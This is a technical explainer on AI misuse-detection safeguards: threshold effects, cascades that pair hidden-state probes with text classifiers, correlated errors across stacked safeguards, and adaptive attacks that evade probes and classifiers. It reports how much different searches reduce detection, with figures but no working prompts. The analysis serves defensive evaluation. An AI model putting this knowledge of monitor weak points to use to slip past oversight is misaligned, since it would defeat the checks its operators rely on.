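Some text classifiers do badly at strict thresholds even though they recognise harmful text well. The problem is that many of their scores are nearly identical. Suppose that a classifier gives exactly 1 to 800 of 1,000 attacks and to 100 of 1,000 harmless requests. If it flags every score of 1, it has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. No threshold can bring the FPR down to 1% without losing all 800 attacks, because the wrongly flagged requests have the same score as the attacks. The best one can do is to flag a random tenth of the tied cases:

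*TPR at the target FPR = TPR of the tied cases × target FPR / FPR of the tied cases*

Here that gives 80% × 1% / 10%, or 8%, a tenth of the original TPR.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a classifier for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and at an FPR of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its usual TPR. Na's own classifier, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing any reasoning, and its scores were spread more evenly. It was also slightly better at recognising harmful answers (F1 of 77.3% against 76.6%) and took 0.07 seconds instead of about 10.

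ResponseGuard still needs a strict threshold. When Na applied it to answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Well-spread scores let a provider lower that rate gradually by raising the threshold, but the higher threshold may catch few attacks.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as a safety classifier and tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning increased its accuracy but lowered its average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 40.0% to 13.8%.

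The researchers then interrupted the reasoning after each token to see how the score changed. In one example with a different Llama model, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong answer. Across many such mistakes, confidence tended to grow during the reasoning. The most confident errors then scored as high as attacks, so a stricter threshold couldn't separate them.

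Asking a classifier to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve this. Chegini and colleagues tried it with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and compared the stated numbers with the model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". With reasoning switched off, the stated numbers gave an average TPR of 10.0% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 30.6% for the probabilities. Models tend to state only a few different numbers, so more scores tie. With reasoning switched on, it did help to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised its TPR at an FPR of 1% from 21.5% to 40.1%.

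Reasoning doesn't always make results worse at strict thresholds. On a test of whether answers about COVID-19 agreed with a source, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. Its FPR on this test was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so there were few confident false positives to remove.

A probe that beats a reasoning classifier at an FPR of 1% may therefore do so because its scores are better spread out, not because it has access to hidden states. Comparing the probe with a text classifier that scores in a single pass avoids much of this problem. Probes can also have tied scores if the software rounds probabilities such as 0.9997 and 0.9999 to 1. Storing the pre-sigmoid score keeps such cases in order, so the developer can still set a strict threshold between them.

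## Combining detectors to reach a very low false positive rate

A provider can run a probe on all its traffic and a text classifier only on the exchanges that the probe flags. This arrangement, in which a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, is called a cascade.

### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

A flag from the first stage of a cascade leads to a second check, so a false alarm there costs some computation but doesn't by itself refuse anyone. If the system refuses only what both stages flag, its error rates are:

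*FPR of the cascade = FPR of stage 1 × share of those false alarms that stage 2 also flags*

*TPR of the cascade = TPR of stage 1 × share of those detected attacks that stage 2 also flags*

If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade has an FPR of 0.05%.

The benefit comes from the looser threshold in the first stage. The detector in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores of equal spread, catches only 17% of attacks on its own at an FPR of 0.05%. As a first stage with an FPR of 5.5%, it passes on 77% of them. The other 23% never reach the second stage, so the first threshold has to be loose enough to pass on nearly all attacks.

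Cunningham, Wei and colleagues followed this reasoning in their first cascade, which used two text classifiers. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests, and about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier.

### One million exchanges in Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's later production system replaces the first text classifier with a probe on the hidden states of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to classify exchanges. In December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without affecting the answers.

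Of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 to the classifier. The classifier cleared about 99% of these, and the system would have refused the remaining 500 or so.

The 500 refusals amount to a flag rate of 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, including any real attempts to get help with weapons. If 100 of the 500 refusals were of real attempts, the false positive rate would be about 0.04%.

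The system doesn't require both detectors to flag an exchange. Once the probe has escalated it, the system computes a weighted average of the two scores, taken before the sigmoid:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

A high score from one detector can therefore make up for a middling score from the other. The table compares this method with a rule that refuses only if both scores are above 2. We assume the probe escalates when its score is above 0 and the system refuses when the final score is above 2.5. These thresholds are invented for illustration.

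| Probe score | Classifier score | Weighted average | Both must exceed 2 | Anthropic's type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | Allow | Refuse |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Refuse | Allow |
| 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.9 | Allow | Allow |
| −1.0 | 8.0 | 3.05 | Allow | Allow, because the probe never escalates it |

Averaging the scores keeps information that a yes-or-no vote discards. In the second row, the probe's score is very high and the classifier's is intermediate, which may be better evidence of an attack than two scores just above their thresholds. The last row shows the limit of the design. The average would be high enough for a refusal, but the system never computes it because the probe's low score ends the check first.

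On Anthropic's fixed set of jailbreaks, averaging a probe with the Haiku classifier helped much more than averaging two text classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which somewhat inflates every pair's results. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the result probably doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen.

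### Cost and refusal rates of four systems

The paper compares four systems that Anthropic built in succession. Compute is relative to the first system.

| System | Compute | Production traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and separate output filter | 100% | 0.073% | 730 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 360 |
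| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 500 |

The production system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and an eighth of that of the earlier cascade. Simple arithmetic accounts for the second saving. Let the cost of running the Haiku classifier on all traffic be 1. The first classifier in the earlier cascade is about a third as expensive and runs on everything, while the Haiku classifier runs on 10% of traffic:

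*cascade of two text classifiers: 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43*

*production system: almost 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055*

The ratio is about 8. The first stage of the earlier cascade used 77% of the compute, so replacing it with a probe removed most of the total. The comparison with the single exchange classifier also includes savings unrelated to cascades, since the newer second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. According to Anthropic, the production system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

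The production system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the earlier cascade, or about 140 more exchanges per million. But it uses less compute and is more robust, since human testers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt than in any of the other systems. Part of the difference in refusals may be due to the traffic. The systems guarded different Claude models, and a caption in the paper gives the measurement period as the first week after each deployment, although the main text describes a month of shadow deployment for the production system.

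The table also shows that a system whose threshold was chosen on WildChat can refuse a smaller share of production traffic than intended. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers in 2025. The first row of the table is instead a later implementation of the same general design, with a refusal rate of 0.073%. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about 32%. The original system and the later one had different classifiers and traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% can't be credited to the probe or the cascade.

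### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe for cyberattack requests with a Gemini model in a different way. Their cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- *probe score at or below τ₁: allow*
- *probe score between τ₁ and τ₂: use the language model's verdict*
- *probe score at or above τ₂: flag*

In the cascade, the language model checks only the cases where the probe's output is uncertain. When it checked about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone.

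To choose the thresholds, one can imagine starting with a system that sends every case to the language model. The developer then lets the probe decide the *k* lowest-scoring cases, which it allows, and the *m* highest-scoring cases, which it flags. The change in error is the sum of two separate parts:

*added error = L(k) + R(m)*

Here *L* is the error added by allowing the lowest-scoring cases without a second check, and *R* is the error added by flagging the highest-scoring cases without one. *L* and *R* don't depend on each other, so the developer can repeatedly let the probe alone decide whichever group adds the least error per language model call saved. The added error can be negative because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the language model it uses. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model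 made the results worse.

A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Checking 8% of cases would normally cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all, so the cascade presumably sent fewer or shorter prompts to Flash in this setting. Cascades with Flash also had lower errors than cascades with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's written reasoning. The saving in cost is much better established than the improvement in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and the researchers drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data.

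This design is also less suited to a very low FPR than Anthropic's. A harmless request with an extreme probe score gets no second check:

*FPR = share of harmless cases at or above τ₂ + share between the thresholds × FPR of the language model on those cases*

If the target false positive rate is 0.1%, τ₂ has to be strict enough that fewer than one harmless case in 1,000 exceeds it. The language model's false positives also count toward the 0.1%. If it checks 8% of harmless traffic and wrongly flags 1% of what it checks, that adds 0.08%, which leaves only 0.02% for the probe. Kramár and colleagues don't report the cascade's TPR at a fixed FPR, so their results don't show how it would perform at 0.1%.

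### Detectors that make the same mistakes

A second detector helps only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same prompts. If they miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

*share of attacks that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )*

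Replacing the miss rates with false positive rates in the same formula gives the share of harmless requests that both detectors wrongly flag. The table shows the results for two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both miss | Harmless requests that both flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 0.31% |
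| 0.5 | 12.0% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.00% |

A correlation of 0.1 between two detectors' errors increases the share of attacks that both miss by less than half, but it makes shared false alarms eleven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Multiplying two small false positive rates can therefore greatly underestimate how often both detectors raise a false alarm. Such correlations are plausible because a probe and a text classifier might both wrongly flag a toxicology student's questions.

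A provider can combine two detectors by refusing a request when either one flags it. An attack then has to get past both, but the system also refuses every harmless request that either detector wrongly flags. Refusing only when both detectors flag a request reduces these false alarms, but the system then misses any attack that either detector misses.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic used rank correlation as evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different errors. They ranked jailbreak attempts by each detector's score and measured how similar the rankings were. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier were less similar than those from the two text classifiers, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. This is consistent with the larger gain from averaging with a probe. But a low correlation alone doesn't show that combining detectors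 will help, because a detector that gave random scores would also be uncorrelated with the others.

The rankings also covered only jailbreak attempts, so they don't show whether the two detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. The test of averaged scores is more informative here because it set each combination's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Any shared false alarms would have forced a stricter threshold and reduced the gain.

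### A stack of seven safeguards

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, published in August 2026, tested a stack of safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. Any one safeguard could block a request. The stack had two filters for unusual wording, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters, and two probes, one on an early layer and one on a middle layer. It also had a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers.

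The researchers used 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless prompts written to match them, and 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much. They counted a harmless prompt as refused if either a safeguard blocked it or the model declined to answer.

| | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| System prompt alone, the worst single safeguard | 39% | 86% |
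| Prompts refused with at least one of the seven safeguards when tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The third row is the natural prediction for a stack in which any safeguard can block. It is lower than the prediction that assumes independence because the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts. But with the full stack, the model refused 83% of the matched prompts, including 23 that no safeguard alone had caused it to refuse. This is probably because two of the safeguards change how the model behaves. The system prompt changes the context in which the model reads a request, and the voting method changes the request itself. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone, which the formula for correlated errors doesn't cover.

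The estimates for attacks were too optimistic as well. The researchers ran an automated search for jailbreaks against each safeguard separately, then against the whole stack. With all seven safeguards, only 2% of attacks succeeded, but the rate was about the same with the text classifier alone, so there was almost nothing to compare. Without the text classifier, the other six let through 57% of attacks. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate was 47%, the share of harmful requests for which all six had failed. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five reduced attack success by about 7 percentage points. The two probes together let through 75%, slightly more than the better probe alone.

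The researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily. There the six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%. All seven together refused all 500 harmless prompts, but the unprotected model already refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts, so this result is weak evidence about the stack.

The study couldn't confirm that shared blind spots caused these disappointing results. For Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, leaving out the text classifier, were between 0.49 and 0.65. But when the researchers ran the same search twice against the model with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had an average correlation of 0.62. Much of the apparent agreement between safeguards therefore arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever protects the model.

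These correlations aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic compared the rankings of continuous scores on one fixed set of attacks. The seven-safeguard study compared successes and failures on the same harmful requests, but with a different prompt optimised against each safeguard.

The refusal rates are even less comparable. A stack that blocks whenever any safeguard flags a prompt will accumulate false alarms, whereas Anthropic's second stage mostly clears cases that the first has flagged. Anthropic's detectors also don't alter the prompt, so they can't interact the way the system prompt and the voting method did. The 83% was measured on harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, and the 0.05% on ordinary traffic, very little of which concerns weapons. The seven-safeguard study is a good reason to test an assembled system before relying on it, but it isn't evidence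 that a probe and a trained classifier fail on the same inputs.

### Cascades in use in 2026

Both companies have deployed probes. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, but the error rates in their paper come from test sets. Anthropic has extended its two-stage design from weapons to cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model whose verdict is combined with the probe's to make the final decision. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, emphasizing long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

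In a test of writing software exploits, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The test wasn't an attempt to evade them, and the model may already have done part of the work by the time a run was flagged.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system on most interfaces passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. This makes a higher FPR easier to tolerate, and Anthropic accepted one. In a post about its approach to jailbreaks, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

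When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from December 2025, because it is a share of sessions instead of queries, covers several subjects, and includes requests that the safeguards were right to flag. If each session had 20 independent exchanges, a flag rate of 0.25% per exchange would affect 4.9% of sessions.

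*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that an update has since cut flagged biology requests, which are passed to the weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Readers can't calculate the rate after the update without knowing the rate before it.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same two stages for cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe that escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity, which makes it similar to a topic filter. OpenAI's two-tier system for biology also worked this way in 2025, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. The card says the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

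These comparisons also depend on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. The September card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", whereas the post on the safety margin counts any harmless prompt that the classifier blocks. A blocked harmless request inside the margin is a false positive by the second definition but arguably not the first. The same classifier could therefore have two very different false positive rates.

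## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. How much this helps depends on what the attacker knows about the detector, what access they have to the model, and how many attempts they can make.

Researchers usually test detectors against an attacker who has full access to the guarded model, the detector and its threshold, and can work out how any change to a prompt affects the score. A chatbot user can only send prompts and see whether the system answers. Assuming full access is partly artificial, since anyone who runs the model on their own computers can switch the detector off. It is more realistic when a provider runs an open model, because attackers can study their own copy. It is also a useful stress test, since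 a detector that withstands this attacker should also withstand one with less access.

### Counting only attempts that do harm

Anyone can evade a detector by asking for a cake recipe. A jailbreak that obtains a harmful answer is equally useless to the attacker if the detector flags it in time. Tests with adaptive attackers therefore need a joint measure, which counts an attempt only if it both escapes detection and obtains a harmful answer:

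*joint rate = (attempts that escape detection and obtain a harmful answer) / (all attempts)*

This is the attack success rate with the detector in place. Some papers instead use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer whether or not the detector flags them, which we will call *H*.

*H* and the TPR don't determine the joint rate. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, of which 50 would obtain a harmful answer if there were no detector, and the detector flags 40. If it flags only attempts that would have worked, ten get through. If it flags only attempts that the model would have refused anyway, all 50 get through. In general:

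*H − TPR ≤ joint rate ≤ the smaller of H and 1 − TPR*

(The joint rate also can't be negative, so the lower limit is zero when the TPR is larger than *H*.)

In the MTK paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate the joint rate as *H* × (1 − TPR), which would give 30% in this example. The estimate is exact only if the detector is equally likely to flag attempts that would work and attempts that would fail. The researchers used this estimate when they retested several detectors, with thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, against attackers who had full access and adapted their attacks to each detector. The last column of the table follows from the inequality above.

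| Detector | Guarded model | *H* | Attacks flagged | Estimated joint rate | Possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Llama-2-7B | 81% | 4% | 78% | 77% to 81% |
| HiddenDetect | Vicuna-7B | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Llama-2-7B | 57% | 12% | 50% | 45% to 57% |
| GradSafe | Vicuna-7B | 81% | 0% | 81% | 81% |
| MTK | Llama-2-7B | 72% | 76% | 17% | 0% to 24% |
| MTK | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 85% | 13% | 3% to 15% |

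HiddenDetect performed badly against attackers who adapted to it, however one calculates the result. On Llama-2, it caught 83% of attacks of the same general type that ignored the detector. Once the attackers adapted, it caught 4%, less than the 9% of harmless prompts it flagged in the same test. Two other hidden-state detectors had estimated joint rates between 48% and 92%.

MTK did much better, but there are two reasons to be cautious about its results. First, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set its threshold on Dolly prompts. Tests by Tehabsim and colleagues showed that such a threshold is too low for real users' prompts, and a higher one would presumably catch fewer adaptive attacks. Second, MTK's score depends on ranks, which an attacker can't optimise directly, so the attackers in this test used an approximation of the score. A better approximation might help more attacks evade detection.

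The sample may also have been small. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried 27 variants of the attack on Llama-2, and nearly all the detection rates they report are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 attacks per variant. If so, MTK's 76% means it caught 16 of 21 attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 89%. The estimated joint rate did not exceed 19% in any variant. In one variant, MTK caught only 29% of the attacks, but only 21% of all the attacks obtained a harmful answer, so the estimated joint rate was 15%. Judged by TPR alone, this variant would have looked by far the most dangerous.

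### Why strict thresholds are fragile

Suppose scores for harmless inputs have a mean of 0, scores for attacks have a mean of 4, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker then finds a way to lower the attack scores.

| Mean of attack scores | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (before adapting) | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
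| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 64% | 37% | 14% |

After a drop of 2, the detector misses 86 attacks in 100 at an FPR of 0.1%, up from 18. The average attack still scores higher than about 98% of harmless prompts, and the AUROC of 0.92 would look respectable in a paper. A jailbreak can score higher than most harmless prompts and still evade the detector, as long as it stays below the threshold that only 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts exceed.

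A lower FPR requires a higher threshold, so an attacker can escape detection with a smaller change. In this example, the average attack's score must fall by 2.4 to escape at an FPR of 5%, by 1.7 at 1% and by 0.9 at 0.1%. These averages also make the detector look more robust than it is, because an attacker can try many versions of a prompt and needs only one that scores below the threshold.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found a much larger drop in a real probe, a linear one on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B. The probe separated harmful from harmless benchmark prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. The researchers then ran a search for jailbreaks that could check every candidate against the probe and its threshold. The probe blocked none of the 300 adapted prompts, which scored on average 66 points lower than the plain versions of the same requests.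 The highest score among them was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2.

With the probe in place, 73% of attempts obtained a harmful answer, compared with 74% without any safeguard. Lowering the probe's threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it already flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording. Catching even one of the adapted prompts would have required a threshold more than five points lower.

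The attacker's knowledge of the probe made little difference to these results, because a strong search run without the probe also found prompts that evaded it. The researchers tested each safeguard on the prompts that the search had prepared against the other safeguards and against the unprotected model. The probe blocked only 30 of these 800 prompts. Of the 100 prepared against the unprotected model, 76 obtained a harmful answer without the probe and 75 with it.

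On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the corresponding probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. For those 48 requests, the search had found no way past the probe within its budget. Only one of them had led to a harmful answer when the researchers attacked the model without the probe. The probe was therefore mostly blocking attempts that the model would have refused anyway, which is when a TPR is most misleading.

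### Does a harmful answer need hidden states that a detector can recognise?

Supporters of hidden-state detectors can argue that rewording a request changes only its surface, whereas the model still has to do the same harmful work internally. For this to stop an adaptive attacker, three things must be true:

- *necessity: the model can't give a harmful answer without hidden states of a particular kind*
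- *coverage: the detector flags all hidden states of that kind*
- *separation: harmless requests don't produce hidden states that the detector flags*

If all three hold, an attacker can evade the detector only by going without the harmful answer, and the provider can enforce this without refusing many harmless requests.

A model probably can't explain how to do something without representing it in its hidden states, but those states needn't mark it as harmful. Detectors such as HiddenDetect look for signs of refusal, but a harmful answer doesn't require them, since a successful jailbreak is by definition one that the model doesn't refuse.

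The strongest evidence against coverage comes from Bailey and colleagues, who found in 2024 that attackers could often reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while the model kept giving harmful answers. The probes had learned to recognise the hidden states that harmful requests normally produce, but the model could also give harmful answers from other hidden states. Derya and Sunar point out that these attackers needed more than the ability to choose words. They could also alter the numerical vectors that the model receives as input, which an ordinary user can't do.

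JBShield failed against attackers who could change only the text, although its developers had reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and up to 600 optimisation steps per request. Averaged over five set-ups, 46% of the attacks escaped detection and obtained an unsafe answer. The most successful set-up for the attacker worked on 47 of 100 requests, or 53% of the 88 for which the search produced a candidate. JBShield flagged none of the attacks in that set-up, because the attacker had to lower only one of the detector's two scores.

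Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each type of prompt didn't fix the problem. The joint rate ranged from 44% to 64% and didn't consistently improve with more examples. JBShield has a second component that alters the hidden states of suspicious prompts to make the model behave more safely. With this component on, the best attack in the main test still succeeded 31% of the time.

Derya and Sunar couldn't find the code or a detailed description of the developers' own adaptive attack, so they couldn't explain why it had failed. The gap between 0% and 53% is a good reason to distrust adaptive tests in which the inventors of a defence also design the attack. This applies to MTK and to Derya and Sunar's own detector.

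The probe on Vicuna flagged 26% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and 15% of a second collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. This is evidence against separation, because it suggests that some harmless requests produce hidden states similar to those of harmful ones, at least as measured by this probe.

Lowering the threshold improves coverage but worsens separation. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector flags only extreme scores, which protects harmless users but leaves an attacker many unflagged scores to aim for. A better detector can reduce this tradeoff.

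### Does hiding from a detector have a cost?

However, evading a detector may make the model's answers worse. Bailey and colleagues found this on a harder task, writing database queries. If the same holds for dangerous tasks, an attacker might escape detection but get a poor answer. A single result doesn't establish this, and many harmful requests are easier than writing database queries. But the possibility is a reason to measure how useful the harmful answers are, and not just whether the model refused.

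Derya and Sunar suggest a more specific obstacle for attackers who face RTV, their detector of prompts that resemble neither harmless prompts nor plain harmful ones. They argue that preventing a refusal conflicts with evading the detector, because changing the hidden states enough to prevent a refusal makes them look unlike those of harmless prompts.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 attacks they had prepared against JBShield rather than RTV. RTV caught all of them with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% with it set for 1%. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold, and tested two adapted attacks on 100 requests each. The better attack succeeded on 7% of requests (95% interval about 3% to 14%). It used an average of 515 of the 600 permitted steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

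Derya and Sunar cite two more observations as evidence of the conflict. Every attack that evaded RTV also stopped the model from refusing, but many attacks that stopped the refusal didn't evade RTV, so evading the detector was the harder part. The successful attacks also needed only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a few requests were easy and that more steps wouldn't have helped much with the rest.

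However, the conflict can't be absolute, because the model doesn't refuse ordinary harmless prompts and their hidden states look harmless. It may be difficult to achieve both while the prompt still contains a harmful request. The test of this is also weaker than it seems, because one of the formulas that guided the adapted attacks, as printed, appears to reward them for being detected. If the experiment used the formula in that form, the 7% could be far too low.

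Even if the 7% is right, it applies to one model and to a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. At a threshold meant to flag 1%, RTV missed 19% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and the researchers didn't run the adapted attacks at that threshold. They also didn't test attackers with the kind of access that Bailey and colleagues assumed.

### Text classifiers have the same problem

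Adaptive attackers may also defeat detectors that don't use hidden states. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also tested a text classifier with 8 billion parameters. Both attack families in the study could check prompts against whichever safeguard they faced, but one evaluated a median of 720 candidates per request and the other 24.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Joint rate, family with 720 candidates | Joint rate, family with 24 candidates |
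|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Text classifier | 3% | 19% |

The text classifier was far better than the probe against the family with the larger budget. This wasn't because it refused more harmless requests, since the system refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts with either safeguard. On the second collection of harmless prompts, though, the system refused 35% with the text classifier and 25% with the probe.

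The other family got past the text classifier about six times as often, although it evaluated only a thirtieth as many candidates. Its joint rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% it achieved with no safeguard. A developer who had tested only the first family would have thought that the classifier stopped nearly all attacks. Since the more successful family used a smaller budget, its advantage must come from the kind of prompts it produced.

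Differences in search budget can also distort comparisons between a protected and an unprotected model. On Llama-2, the attack with the larger budget had a joint rate of 30% with the middle-layer probe and 15% with no safeguard. The search against each safeguard started from the best prompts found against the unprotected model and then continued for longer. The probe almost certainly didn't help the attacker, who would probably have done better against the unprotected model too with the same total effort.

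The researchers used a language model to judge which answers were harmful. When it judged the same answer twice, its two verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed about 5% of the time. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they make differences of a few percentage points hard to interpret.

### What repeated attempts add

In Google DeepMind's tests of its probes for Gemini, the attacker had less access. An attacker model rewrote requests for help with cyberattacks, and an attempt counted as a success only if the monitor didn't flag it and the answer was harmful. To judge the answer, another model compared it with the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This helps avoid counting rewrites that evade the detector by making the request harmless.

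Kramár and colleagues included these rewritten requests, which are attacks disguised as stories, in their comparison of detectors. With the stricter thresholds from their earlier weighting, the selected probe design missed 70% of them instead of 42%, while its FPR on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%. AlphaEvolve's probe missed 60% at an FPR of 0.05%, up from 28% at about 0.1%. The thresholds may not explain the whole difference, because the change of weighting may also have led the researchers to select different training runs. But we would expect an increase in misses if many of these attacks scored just above the looser thresholds.

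These were single attempts, so the attacker couldn't learn from failure. In a separate trial with 100 requests, Kramár and colleagues gave the attacker model up to ten rounds per request and told it after each round whether it had evaded the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The feedback didn't help. They calculated that independent attempts, each starting afresh, would have worked better.

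A single attempt succeeded 20% of the time on average, and 26% after the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker model's instructions. If every request were equally hard, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time at the first rate and 95% at the second. The real figures would be lower, because some requests are harder than others and retrying doesn't help with those that have no chance of succeeding.

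An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need access to the detector. A provider can limit attempts by suspending accounts after repeated flags, but it would have to avoid suspending people who trigger false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They present probes as a low-compute safeguard to use alongside others.

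### Attackers without access to the model's internals

The most encouraging results come from outside testers who attacked Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related requests. The testers could send prompts to the protected model and read its answers, but had no access to its hidden states. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all eight of its questions.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. They called it universal if it did so for all eight. The table gives the results for the four systems Anthropic built in succession.

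| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and separate output filter | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. The universal jailbreaks for the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

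These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 53% for JBShield, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic counted every prompt its testers sent, including failures on the way to a working jailbreak, while Derya and Sunar counted each request once, after a search that took an average of 40 steps. Their attacker also needed only one unsafe answer per prompt, whereas Anthropic's testers needed a method that produced detailed answers to most of the eight questions. The difference in difficulty is probably real, but these figures are not enough to calculate its size.

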